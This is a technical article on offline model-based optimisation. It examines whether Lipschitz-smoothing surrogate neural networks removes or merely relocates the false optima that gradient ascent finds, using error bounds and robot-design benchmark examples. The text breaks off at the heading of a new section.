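# Whether Lipschitz-smoothed surrogate models remove exploitable optima or move them elsewhere

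## Learned objectives, gradient ascent and the ways to make a model smooth

Offline model-based optimisation is the search for a better design using only a fixed record of past designs and their measured scores. Engineers and scientists use it when each new measurement is slow or expensive, as with proteins, superconducting materials or robot bodies. They fit a model to the record and look for the design with the highest predicted score before building anything. The model is called a surrogate because it stands in for the true objective, the real score of a design, which the search cannot query. In their review *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) locate the main difficulty beyond the recorded data, where the surrogate has little data to constrain its predictions. A search can end there at a spurious optimum, a design that the surrogate rates highly but the true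 objective rates poorly. One remedy is to make the surrogate smooth by limiting how fast its prediction can change as the design changes. This may not remove spurious optima, and the search may simply end at different ones.

### Climbing a fitted model

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) poses the problem with a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant. Each design is a list of 60 numbers that set the size, orientation and position of the robot's limbs. A physics simulator runs the design for 100 time steps under a controller trained beforehand on many body shapes, and faster designs score higher. The dataset holds 25,009 designs with their scores. The optimiser sees only the lowest-scoring 60 per cent and must use them to propose a fast design.

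Write x_i for a recorded design and y_i for its score. The usual first step is to train a neural network f̂ on the N recorded pairs so as to minimise the mean squared error

(1/N) Σ (f̂(x_i) − y_i)².

The second step is gradient ascent on the trained network. Starting from a recorded design x_0, the optimiser repeats the update

x_{t+1} = x_t + η∇f̂(x_t),

where the gradient ∇f̂(x_t) is the list of slopes of the prediction along each of the 60 numbers, and η is a step size. After T steps the optimiser hands over x_T as its proposal. The true objective f appears nowhere in the update, so a wrong turn early on meets no correction later.

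Trabucco and colleagues ran this procedure for 200 steps from each of the 128 best visible designs. They scaled scores so that 0 and 1 are the worst and best in the full collection, including the hidden bodies. The best visible Ant scored 0.565. After the climb, the best of the 128 bodies scored 0.293 on average over eight runs, and the median body 0.134, so the search produced worse bodies than the best one already on record. On a task of designing short DNA sequences that bind a protein, the same procedure raised the best score from 0.439 to 0.977. The published Ant figures are true scores without the surrogate's predictions, so they do not show how large the overestimate was. But a small enough step up the gradient raises the prediction, so if the true score falls during that step, the two are moving in opposite directions.

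### Why the search finds overestimates

A surrogate's prediction is the true score plus an error, f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x), so a search that maximises the prediction favours designs where either is high. Even a surrogate whose errors average zero will therefore typically overestimate the score at its own maximum. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true score of 10, and the surrogate's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 13.2, and everything above 10 is error.

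Gradient ascent makes matters worse because, unlike picking from a fixed list, it can build up error along many coordinates at once. If the surrogate's slope is wrong by only 0.05 in each of the Ant's 60 numbers, shifting every number by 0.5 in the direction that inflates the prediction adds 60 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the error. The regression loss keeps errors down only at the recorded designs. Kumar and Geng (2021), in *Designs from data*, compare the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong.

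Searching far from the data is risky, but staying close to it is at best a partial solution. Kumar and Geng point out that the search usually has to move at least somewhat away from the data to beat the best recorded design. Their toy example is the function f(x, y) = −x² − y², which is highest at (0, 0). Some recorded designs have a good x and others have a good y, and a model fitted to them can combine the two into a design better than any recorded. If the data had all lain along a thin line parallel to the x-axis, this improvement would not have been possible.

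Kumar and Geng group all the false peaks together as "out-of-distribution" designs, but it helps to separate two shapes when considering the effect of smoothing. A spike is a narrow peak in the prediction close to recorded designs, where the network passes near the recorded scores but rises sharply between them. A runaway trend is wide and gentle. For example, if the recorded Ants run faster as their legs get longer, up to the longest legs in the file, the surrogate continues that trend past the length at which a real body would fall over. A straight upward trend has no peak, so the search stops when it runs out of steps or reaches the edge of the permitted range. "Spurious optimum" covers that endpoint too, since the optimiser returns it as its answer.

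### The Lipschitz constant

Slope is what tells these two shapes apart, and the Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope a function has anywhere. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, defines it as the largest ratio of change in output to distance moved in input, over all pairs of inputs u and v:

K = sup |f̂(u) − f̂(v)| / ‖u − v‖.

Suppose a surrogate predicts 2.0 for one body and 2.6 for another at distance 0.3. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the Lipschitz constant K is at least 2, though another pair may give a higher ratio. For a differentiable function on a convex region (one without holes or dents), K equals the maximum length of the gradient. For example, the function 3a + 4b has the gradient (3, 4) everywhere, which has length 5, so K = 5.

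A spike that rises by 3 within a distance of 0.1 has a slope of 30. A trend that rises by 0.5 per unit of distance, over a distance of 10, ends 5 units up, higher than the spike. A slope cap of K = 1 rules out the spike but allows the trend. It also allows the 60 small slope errors in the Ant example, which make a gradient of length 0.05 × √60, or about 0.39, if the true objective is flat there. Smoothing may therefore move the search to another false optimum. These examples don't establish that it does, because training under a cap changes the whole fitted function and may change the trend along with the spikes. Nor does a cap on the surrogate alone limit its error, which also depends on how fast the true objective changes.

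That last dependence matters for robot bodies. Trabucco and colleagues took a recorded design of a second robot, the D'Kitty, varied only the orientation of the base of one front leg, and found that a small turn could sharply reduce the score. A surrogate with a low Lipschitz cap cannot match such a steep drop, so it must overestimate the score on the low side or underestimate it on the high side.

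The Lipschitz constant also depends on units. Changing limb length from metres to centimetres makes every slope along that coordinate a hundred times smaller. On continuous tasks, Trabucco and colleagues rescale each design variable and the scores to a standard deviation of 1 before they run gradient ascent, so a cap of 1 limits the change in score to one standard deviation per unit of distance in the rescaled space. K = 1 may be quite a different limit in two papers that scale their data differently.

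"Smooth" here means having a limited slope, so a smooth function can still have corners or bend abruptly. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) shows this with a rounded activation function whose slope never exceeds 1 but whose curvature grows without limit as the rounding gets tighter. Input smoothness also differs from weight sensitivity, which is how much a prediction changes when the surrogate's parameters change and the design stays fixed. The two are easy to confuse because descriptions of offline methods such as RoMA discuss smoothness and robustness together.

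### Three ways to limit the slope

**Spectral normalisation** works on the weights. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, devised it for image generation, where one network produces pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. It applies equally to a surrogate. A simple feedforward network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and passing each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The most that a matrix W can stretch any vector is its spectral norm σ(W), which equals its largest singular value. The common activation ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, never increases a distance. Stretch factors multiply along the chain, so for L layers

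K ≤ σ(W_1) × σ(W_2) × … × σ(W_L).

Layers with norms 2, 1.5 and 3 give an upper bound of 9 on the network's Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation replaces each matrix W by W / σ(W) throughout training, which makes every norm, and therefore the bound, 1. An engineer who wants a steeper surrogate can set a separate cap c for each layer and shrink only the matrices whose norms exceed it, as *Successive Convexification* does. The bound holds everywhere in the design space, even far from the recorded data, because it depends only on the weights.

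The product of the layers' norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and often a loose one. Take two layers with no activation between them, where the first doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, yet together they shrink every vector to a fifth of its length. Computing the exact constant of a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in the worst case. Luo cites an estimate for the idealised case in which the layers' most-stretched directions are random and unrelated. In that case the true constant is smaller than the product by a factor of about π for each layer after the first, which makes it roughly a tenth of the product for three layers. The directions in trained layers are not unrelated, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, a surrogate with a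 nominal cap of 1 may have a true constant far below 1, and may fit the recorded scores badly as a result. Tight caps can also make training fail. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026), a paper on controlling walking robots, reports that an earlier Lipschitz-limited network design collapsed under a tight cap at both settings tried, while the paper's own architecture converged.

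The guarantee depends on how σ(W) is computed and on which activations and layers the network uses. Training code usually estimates σ(W) by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so after few iterations a "normalised" layer can stretch distances by a factor slightly above 1. Some activations are also a little steeper than ReLU. Luo gives maximum slopes of about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU, and five Swish layers would raise the bound by a factor of 1.6. Standard dot-product self-attention, the core of transformer networks, has no finite global Lipschitz constant, so a surrogate built on it needs a different construction.

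**A gradient penalty** works on the training loss. Alongside the squared error, the network pays for steepness at a set of chosen points. One version suited to a surrogate adds

λ × the average of max(0, ‖∇f̂(x)‖ − K)²,

where λ sets how much steepness costs. The version for image generation that Miyato and colleagues discuss pulls the gradient's length towards exactly 1, from below as well as above, at points on lines between real and generated images. For a surrogate the natural points are recorded designs, or points between them. Miyato and colleagues object that penalties of this type cannot reach the space outside the samples without some heuristic for placing points there. Gradient ascent is a procedure for going to exactly that space. Even at the chosen points the penalty is an average. With 10,000 points and K = 1, a single point with a slope of 11 adds only 0.01 to it before the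 factor λ, and the training may well leave that point alone.

*Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses a related technique. It turns each design into a vector with a language model, then adds a "Lipschitz loss" that ties distances between those vectors to differences in recorded score. The target constant is the median ratio of score difference to distance among recorded pairs. The paper describes its aim as local smoothness, which is accurate because the loss is calculated only from recorded designs.

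**Input noise** works on the training data. At each pass the trainer replaces a recorded design x_i by x_i + ε, where ε is a small random vector with standard deviation s in every coordinate, and keeps the score y_i as it was. The network then has to give nearly the same prediction throughout a small cloud around each design. If the prediction is close to a straight line across the cloud, the expected squared error works out as

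(f̂(x_i) − y_i)² + s²‖∇f̂(x_i)‖².

To first order, this kind of noise is thus equivalent to a gradient penalty of weight s² at the recorded designs. Like that penalty, it does not constrain the model elsewhere, so noise within a radius of 0.1 has no effect on the model's predictions for a design at distance 5.

The optimiser can instead smooth a surrogate after training, by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of each design it visits. If the predictions all lie within a range of width R and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the averaged surrogate has a slope of at most R / (s√(2π)), about 0.4 R/s, everywhere. However, an ordinary regression network has no limit on its range, and averaging requires many surrogate evaluations at every step. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* gives this extra computation as a reason to bound the network's layers instead.

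Of the three techniques as normally applied, only spectral normalisation sets a proven limit on the slope across the whole design space in advance. A penalty or input noise encourages gentle slopes near the training points. Multiplying the layer norms of any finished feedforward network still gives a valid bound, but neither of these two methods keeps that bound low, so it may be too large to be useful. A trial of input noise is therefore evidence about smoothness near the data, and its result, good or bad, may not apply to a surrogate with a global limit.

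### How to tell removal from relocation

We can measure the effect of smoothing by running the same search on an ordinary surrogate and on a smoothed one, from the same recorded designs and for the same number of steps. The two most useful measurements are taken at each endpoint x_T. The distance to the data is the distance from x_T to the nearest recorded design. The gap is the predicted score minus the true score, f̂(x_T) − f(x_T).

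Smoothing has removed a false optimum if the search on the smoothed surrogate ends at a design with a small gap between prediction and true score, and has moved it if the search ends at a different design whose gap is still large. Suppose the ordinary surrogate leads to a body with a prediction of 1.4, a true score of 0.3 and a distance of 0.8 from the record. If the smoothed surrogate leads to one with a prediction of 0.7 and a true score of 0.6, the false optimum is gone. If it leads to a body at distance 6 with a prediction of 1.3 and a true score of 0.2, the false optimum has moved from a spike near the record to a trend extrapolated far from it. The distance shows where the error went, but a large distance alone doesn't make a design bad, as the toy function with its good x and good y shows.

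It is reasonable to judge whether the gap between predicted and true scores is small against the surrogate's typical error on recorded designs held out from training. Evaluations should also report the true score, because the gap can shrink without the design improving. A strong enough Lipschitz cap makes the surrogate predict nearly the same middling score for every design, which can reduce the gap by lowering the prediction while the design remains poor. The gap will also be small if the search barely leaves its starting point, in which case it has found nothing new.

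### Design-Bench

Most of these measurements need a true objective that the experimenter can consult afterwards, and Design-Bench supplies one for each of its eight tasks. Four tasks have discrete designs (two sets of DNA sequences, drug-like molecules, and neural network architectures), and four have continuous ones (superconductor formulas, the bodies of the Ant and D'Kitty robots, and the 5,126 weights of a controller for a hopping robot). The oracle that serves as the true objective is a lookup table of measurements for the DNA tasks, a training run for the architectures, a simulator for the robots, and a trained random forest, which has errors of its own, for the molecules and superconductors. A method proposes 128 designs, and the oracle scores them all. The 100th percentile score is the best of the 128, and the 50th percentile score is their median; Trabucco and colleagues average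 each over eight runs. The two scores can differ widely. On the Ant task, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES reached a 100th percentile score of 1.214, above anything in the full collection, but its median was −0.045, below the worst body in it. Neither score includes the surrogate's prediction or the distance to the data, so a published Design-Bench result shows how good the endpoints are but not whether a bad one came from a spike or a trend.

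## What a Lipschitz bound proves about prediction error

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a surrogate can overestimate a design that has not been simulated. It depends on the surrogate's Lipschitz constant L̂, the true objective's Lipschitz constant L, and the surrogate's largest error ε on any recorded design. The bound grows linearly with distance from the recorded designs, so it is useful near them and weak far away.

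### The linear error bound

Take any design x, and let x_i be the nearest recorded design, at distance d(x). Between x and x_i the surrogate's prediction changes by at most L̂d(x). At x_i the prediction is within ε of the true score. Between x_i and x the true score changes by at most Ld(x). Adding the three amounts gives

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + (L + L̂) d(x).

With L = 2, L̂ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the error is at most 1.0 for a design at distance 0.3 and at most 9.1 for a design at distance 3. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) covers the case where the surrogate and the true objective have the same Lipschitz constant L, so the bound rises by 2L per unit of distance. The paper adds a term for measurement noise, because a surrogate that matches a noisy record perfectly still differs from the true score by the amount of the noise.

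The ε in the bound is the largest error on any record, whereas training on squared error controls only the average. A root mean squared error of 0.1 over 10,000 records can come from a single record that is off by 10. Using the average error as ε may give a bound that fails near that record.

The bound also restricts where false optima can lie. If the surrogate overestimates a design by G, the distance from that design to every record is at least

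(G − ε) / (L + L̂).

If L = 1, ε = 0.1 and L̂ = 30, a false optimum with an overestimate of G = 3 can lie as close as 0.09 to a record. Smoothing the surrogate to L̂ = 1 raises this minimum distance to 1.45, provided that ε stays the same. The bound therefore proves that smoothing removes tall spikes close to the data, but an overestimate of 3 is still possible beyond a distance of 1.45. Even a flat surrogate, with L̂ = 0, would only raise the minimum distance to 2.9, because the true objective can fall while the prediction stays constant. A flat surrogate would also have a much larger ε.

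*On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023) bounds a model's error over a known pool of candidates using the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest labelled point. If the search may only choose from that pool, the bound covers every design it could select, and an engineer can calculate the fill distance before the search begins. Gradient ascent instead creates new designs as it goes, so d(x) is limited only by the permitted range.

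This bound is exact in some cases, although a worst-case bound may be much larger than any error that occurs. Suppose the records cover the interval from 0 to 1, and the true score is x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that. The surrogate f̂(x) = x fits every record perfectly, and both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1. At x = 3, the prediction is 3 and the true score is −1, so the error is 4. The nearest record is 2 away, so the bound is also (1 + 1) × 2 = 4.

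No surrogate with a smaller Lipschitz constant could fit these records, because any function that passes through them must rise by 1 between x = 0 and x = 1. The false optimum at x = 3 appears because the surrogate extends the trend in the data too far, at a slope no steeper than the slope in the data.

### The true objective's constant is an assumption

An engineer can enforce L̂ by normalising the surrogate's weights, but L depends on how fast true scores change, which no one can control. A cap on L̂ therefore limits errors only in combination with an assumption about L.

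Suppose the true score is still x up to x = 1, but 101 − 100x after that. The records and the surrogate are unchanged, but at x = 3 the true score is now −199, so the error is 202. The surrogate's constant is still 1, while the true score's constant, L, is now 100, and this change can't be detected from the records.

The obvious way to estimate L is to take the steepest slope between any two records. Kůdela and Matoušek (2022), in *Combining Lipschitz and RBF Surrogate Models for High-dimensional Computationally Expensive Problems*, remark that someone who doesn't know the objective is unlikely to know its Lipschitz constant, so they calculate the largest slope between measured points and round it up to the next value on a grid. Without noise, the largest slope between records can never exceed L, but it can be far smaller, as in the example. Kůdela and Matoušek update their estimate after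 each new measurement, which isn't possible offline because there are no new measurements.

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024), a paper on image data, gives a more encouraging result for a model that fits its training data exactly. As the number of training points grows, every new point has a close neighbour in the training set, and the same triangle argument shows that the model's Lipschitz constant also holds for the true function, with a probability that approaches 1. The theorem applies to points drawn from the same source as the training data. In the example, more records between 0 and 1 would confirm a slope of 1 there but leave the region beyond 1 as uncertain as before.

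Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, use a bound based on L_e, the Lipschitz constant of the error |f̂(x) − f(x)|. The error at x is at most the error at the nearest record plus L_e d(x). L_e never exceeds L + L̂ and may be much smaller, because a steep surrogate and a steep true objective can rise and fall together. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that L_e is hard to obtain without structured knowledge of the objective, and suggest estimating it from the differences in error between pairs of records, with statistical confidence limits. This estimate also relies on the error behaving elsewhere as it does among the records.

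The assumption that the true objective has a finite Lipschitz constant L may be false. The D'Kitty robot's score drops sharply after a small turn of one leg's base, so its L is large, if it is finite at all. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) warn in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that encouraging smoothness may be ineffective when the true function is not smooth. Their own method trains the surrogate to give low predictions where a search would end up, and its guarantee assumes that L is finite and that the surrogate's constant L̂ is sufficiently larger than L. A tight cap on L̂ makes that condition harder to meet.

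### The highest and lowest functions through the data

Suppose that L is known and the recorded scores contain no noise. Many functions still pass through every record without exceeding a slope of L, and it is possible to write down the highest and the lowest of them. The construction goes back to McShane and Whitney, and Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, give it in this form:

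upper(x) = min_i (y_i + L‖x − x_i‖)

lower(x) = max_i (y_i − L‖x − x_i‖).

A function that equals y_i at x_i and has a slope of at most L is at most y_i + L‖x − x_i‖ at x. This holds for every record, so the smallest of these limits is the upper bound. Similarly, the lower bound is the largest value of y_i − L‖x − x_i‖. As functions of x, both bounds pass through all the records and have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so either could be the true objective. They differ at x by at most 2Ld(x), where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest record.

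For example, two records on a line have scores of 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and L = 3. At x = 5, the upper function is the smaller of 1 + 15 and 2 + 12, which is 14. The lower function is the larger of 1 − 15 and 2 − 12, which is −10. The true score at x = 5 could therefore be anything from −10 to 14.

The bound was exact in the earlier example with records between 0 and 1 because the surrogate f̂(x) = x is the upper function and the true objective, which turns down at x = 1, is the lower one.

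A search on the upper function moves away from the data, because every term in its formula grows with distance. In the lower function, each term is a recorded score minus a nonnegative amount, so no prediction can exceed the best recorded score, and a search returns the best recorded design. Both surrogates have the same Lipschitz constant, the same perfect fit to the data, and the same linear error bound.

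Surrogates between these extremes can rise or fall away from the data. Sanjuan and colleagues note that any weighted average of the two functions also fits the data and keeps to the slope limit. Near a single isolated record with score y, an average with weight w on the upper function predicts y + (2w − 1)Ld(x). This prediction rises with distance if w is above one half and falls if w is below it. The Lipschitz constraint does not fix w. For a neural network, the training procedure and architecture determine the predictions away from the data, which may rise in one direction and fall in another.

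A good argument for w = ½ is that the midpoint of the two functions is never more than Ld(x) from the truth, which halves the worst-case error. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) build their estimator from this midpoint in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*. In offline optimisation, however, the midpoint never predicts an improvement on the best record, and neither does the fully pessimistic predictor. To see why, let x_j be the record that attains the maximum in the lower function at x. The upper function is at most y_j + L‖x − x_j‖ and the lower function equals y_j − L‖x − x_j‖, so their midpoint is at most y_j. Since the midpoint has the smallest possible worst-case error, a surrogate that predicts an improvement on the best record must have a larger one.

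Kůdela and Matoušek accept that risk deliberately. They minimise a cost, so the lower function is the optimistic one, and it takes low values far from all measured points. They evaluate the true objective at the candidate with the lowest value, and the new measurement corrects the function if the optimism was unfounded. An offline search takes no new measurements, so the same optimism remains uncorrected in the final proposal.

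### From prediction error to the quality of the chosen design

An engineer cares less about the prediction error than about how much worse the chosen design is than the best possible one. This difference is called the regret. Let x* be the true optimum and x̂ the design with the highest prediction. The regret splits into three parts:

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

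The middle part is zero or negative, since no design has a higher prediction than x̂. The regret is therefore at most the surrogate's underestimate at the true optimum plus its overestimate at the chosen design. Suppose the true optimum scores 10 and the surrogate predicts 7 for it, while the chosen design has a prediction of 8 and a true score of 5. The regret is 10 − 5 = 5, and the bound is 3 + 3 = 6.

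Gradient ascent may stop before it reaches the surrogate's maximum. The middle part can then be positive, and the bound must include any amount by which the prediction at the stopping point falls short of the prediction at x*. Substituting the linear error bound for a completed search gives

regret ≤ 2ε + (L + L̂) (d(x*) + d(x̂)).

Keeping the search close to the data makes d(x̂) small, but neither caution nor smoothing changes d(x*), which depends on where the past experiments were. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis. It relates the error that no method can eliminate to the separation between near-optimal designs and the data, and identifies cases in which offline optimisation is unreliable whatever the method.

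Returning the best recorded design without searching always has a regret guarantee at least as good as this one. Its regret is at most Ld(x*), because the true optimum cannot score more than that above its nearest record. With L = L̂ = 1, ε = 0.1, d(x*) = 2 and d(x̂) = 3, the guarantee is a regret of at most 2 for the best record and at most 10.2 for the search. A better proof can't reverse this, because the true objective could always be the lower function from the previous section, in which case no design beats the best record. Searches on surrogates often find better designs in practice because real objectives are more regular than the Lipschitz assumption requires, but the bound doesn't use that extra regularity.

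Even assumptions stronger than a slope limit may not make offline optimisation possible. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review a theorem by Balkanski and Singer about convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimise when they can be queried. Balkanski and Singer constructed a family of such functions, with values between 0 and 1, that a model can learn accurately on average from a reasonable number of samples. Yet no algorithm given only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a solution whose value is much closer than 0.5 to the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on how the input variables divide into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping needed to find it. Balkanski and Singer also proved that offline optimisation remains impossible in general for convex functions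 that are both Lipschitz and strongly convex, meaning that the bowl curves upwards at no less than a fixed rate.

Qian and colleagues also prove that a surrogate need not be accurate everywhere, as long as it is accurate along the path the optimiser takes. For gradient descent on a convex function, the gradients along the path must be accurate. Lipschitz constants do little to guarantee this. The true gradient has length at most L and the surrogate's at most L̂, so the two can differ by as much as L + L̂ if they point in opposite directions. In the example with the turn at x = 1, the surrogate's slope is +1 and the true slope is −1 everywhere beyond the data.

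Lyu and colleagues argue that a surrogate's ranking of designs matters more than the accuracy of its predictions. By that standard, the Lipschitz constant has a weakness as a measure of safety. Dividing all of a surrogate's predictions by 10 cuts the constant to a tenth but doesn't change the ranking or the location of any peak, so a search finds the same false optimum with a lower predicted value. In practice, training to fit the records prevents this uniform shrinking, and any effect of a Lipschitz cap on the choice of design comes from the conflict between satisfying the cap and fitting the records.

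### When the cap is too low

That conflict has a price which is easy to calculate. Suppose that two records at distance 1 have scores that differ by 6, and the cap is L̂ = 2. The two predictions can differ by at most 2, which leaves a discrepancy of 4 for the surrogate to absorb as error. However it divides the 4 between the records, at least one of them has an error of 2 or more. For a whole dataset, the smallest achievable maximum error is

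ε = ½ max (|y_i − y_j| − L̂‖x_i − x_j‖),

where the maximum runs over all pairs of records, and ε is zero if no pair gives a positive value.

A lower cap therefore reduces the coefficient of d(x) in the error bound but increases the constant term. In the example, a surrogate with L̂ = 6 can fit both records. If the true objective also has L = 6, the bound is 12d(x) for that surrogate and 2 + 8d(x) for one with L̂ = 2.

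| Distance to the data | Bound with L̂ = 6 | Bound with L̂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 |

The lower cap gives a better guarantee only beyond a distance of 0.5, half the distance between the two conflicting records. It gives a worse one for designs closer to the data, where the surrogate would otherwise be most reliable. Even at distance 2, a guarantee of 18 may be no more useful in practice than one of 24, because the two recorded scores are only 6 apart.

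The guarantee can also improve while the actual error grows. Suppose the true score is −10x and the records cover the interval from 0 to 1. An uncapped straight-line surrogate matches the true score exactly, at any distance from the records. With the slope capped at L̂ = 1, the least-squares fit is −4.5 − x. The cap lowers the sum L + L̂ from 20 to 11 but raises Suh and colleagues' constant L_e from 0 to 9. At x = 3 the true score is −30 and the capped surrogate predicts −7.5, an overestimate of 22.5. A search for high scores would still move away from this region, because the capped surrogate slopes in the right direction. With many design variables, however, a steep penalty along one variable can offset an apparent gain along another. If the cap flattens that penalty, the search may accept a trade that it would have rejected with the uncapped surrogate.

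The argument for a cap is stronger when the scores are noisy. Two designs at distance 0.01 whose measurements differ by 0.2 through noise alone have a slope of 20 between them, and a surrogate that fits both exactly must be at least that steep. Hong and colleagues point out that if a model passes through every noisy record, its maximum error is at least as large as the largest noise value in the dataset. With normally distributed noise, this value grows without limit as records accumulate, so collecting more data increases the worst error. To avoid this, they average the scores of neighbouring records before constructing the midpoint function. A Lipschitz cap has a similar effect because it forces predictions for nearby designs to be close.

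Sanjuan and colleagues choose the Lipschitz constant from the data instead of fixing a cap in advance. They replace each recorded score with an adjustable fitted value and minimise the misfit to the records plus a penalty η times the Lipschitz constant of the fitted values. If they measure misfit by squared error, or by the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, any positive penalty makes the fitted values smoother than the records. This is because moving the fitted values off the records by a small amount t raises the misfit by order t² but reduces the Lipschitz constant by order t. With absolute error, both changes are of order t, so the fitted values can stay exactly on the records when η is below a certain threshold. An engineer who adds a mild smoothness penalty to a squared-error surrogate should therefore expect it to flatten some real differences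 between designs along with the noise.

### Distance in many dimensions

All of these bounds depend on d(x), and distances are large when designs have many variables. If a design has D independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1 (as after the usual rescaling), the squared difference between two random designs averages 2 per variable, so the typical distance between them is √(2D). This is about 11 for the Ant's 60 variables and about 101 for the 5,126 weights of the Hopper controller.

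With L = L̂ = 1 and scores that have a standard deviation of 1, the error bound is 22 standard deviations at a distance of 11 and 202 at a distance of 101. Both bounds are too loose to rule out any error an engineer might worry about. Measuring from the nearest record instead of a typical one doesn't tighten them enough to help. If the variables are normally distributed, a typical new design with 60 variables is about 8 away from the nearest of 15,000 records. For the Hopper task, which has 3,200 records, the corresponding distance is about 98.

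The bound is weak because it assumes the whole distance runs along the steepest direction. Two random records in the Ant's space are 11 apart, but their standardised scores typically differ by only about 1.4, because most of the distance lies in directions that hardly affect the score. The worst case is therefore very pessimistic for random designs, but less so for gradient ascent, which follows the surrogate's steepest direction at every step.

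More data reduces these distances very slowly. Hong and colleagues show that, without noise, the error of their midpoint estimator shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of records and D is the number of variables. Halving the error takes 4 times as many records with two variables and 2^60 (about a billion billion) times as many with 60. They also cite a result that no neural network whose weights depend continuously on the true objective can achieve a better exponent.

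Real designs are rarely spread evenly through the space. For example, the legs of workable robots may tend to vary together, so the records would lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are variables. *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties* uses the fact that the distance to the nearest neighbour then shrinks as N^(−1/m), where N is the number of records and m is the dimension of the surface. If five underlying factors account for the Ant's 60 variables, halving the distance takes 32 times as many records, which is demanding but conceivable.

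This helps only with new designs on the surface. A design 3 units off the surface remains at least 3 units from every record on it, no matter how many records are added. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues warn that gradient ascent is prone to leave the surface when valid designs occupy a thin region of a high-dimensional space. Records on the surface also contain no information about slopes perpendicular to it, so the surrogate can have any slope up to L̂ in those directions without increasing its error on any record.

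### Scaling and latent spaces

Multiplying all the design variables by the same factor changes the Lipschitz constant but not the error bound, because slopes shrink as much as distances grow. Rescaling the variables unequally does change the bound. For example, the true objective 10a + 0.1b depends only weakly on b and has a Lipschitz constant of about 10. If the surrogate has the same constant, a design at distance 1 from the data along b has an error bound of about 20. Measuring b in units a hundred times larger changes neither the objective nor the design, but the distance becomes 0.01 and the Lipschitz constant about 14, so the bound falls to roughly 0.28.

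Sanjuan and colleagues give each variable a weight in the distance formula, require the weights to add up to 1, and choose those that minimize prediction error. A variable with a weight of zero drops out, so two designs that differ only in that variable have a distance of zero and must receive the same prediction. This is a large gain if the variable is irrelevant. But if it merely happened not to vary much in the records, the error bound will not increase as the search changes that variable, however much the true score changes. Choosing good weights requires knowing how the true objective responds to each variable, which is a more detailed form of the assumption about L.

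Gradient ascent needs continuous inputs, but sequences such as DNA and proteins are discrete. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues represent each sequence by continuous log-probabilities of the possible letters at each position. Other methods train one network to compress sequences into vectors in a continuous latent space and a decoder to turn the vectors back into sequences. The engineer can then give the surrogate a small Lipschitz constant with respect to the latent vector.

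The error bound needs a Lipschitz constant for the true objective in that same latent space, and there may not be one. Suppose the decoder chooses A or C at some position, depending on which side of a boundary the latent vector lies. The sequence with A scores 0.2 and the sequence with C scores 0.9. Two vectors 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the boundary give a slope of 700, and the slope grows without limit as they move closer together. The true score therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of the latent vector. The smooth surrogate changes very little across the boundary, so its prediction is off by at least about 0.35 on at least one side.

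Measuring distance between the sequences themselves, as the number of positions at which they differ, avoids the jump. L is then the largest change in score from a single substitution, which is always finite for sequences of a fixed length. On the task with eight-letter DNA sequences, no design is more than 8 substitutions from the data. However, capping the surrogate's slope in latent space does not cap how much one substitution can change its score, because one changed letter can move the latent vector a long way.

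Encoders can also place very different designs close together. Ataei and colleagues mention this as a known weakness of deep kernel learning, which makes predictions from distances between learned features and may assign the same features to inputs that are far apart. If two proteins with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 share one latent vector, any surrogate that works on that vector is off by at least 0.4 for one of them. If only one of the two is in the dataset, the other has a latent distance of zero to the data, so the bound calculated in latent space does not reflect this error.

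Ataei and colleagues derive an error bound for models that work in two stages. Suppose the true objective consists of an inner function that produces features and an outer function that turns them into a score, and the model has a learned version of each. The total error is at most the outer stage's error at the learned features, plus the inner stage's error multiplied by the outer stage's Lipschitz constant. If that constant is 3, an error of 0.5 in the features adds at most 1.5 to the error in the score. To apply this bound to an encoder, an engineer would need to know how far its features are from the true ones, which training it only to compress sequences does not measure.

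## Where gradient ascent goes on a smoothed model

A cap on the model's slope rules out tall spikes near the data but allows gentle trends, so the effect of smoothing depends on where the search goes once the spikes are gone. An example with one design variable shows both possible outcomes.

### A spike and a trend

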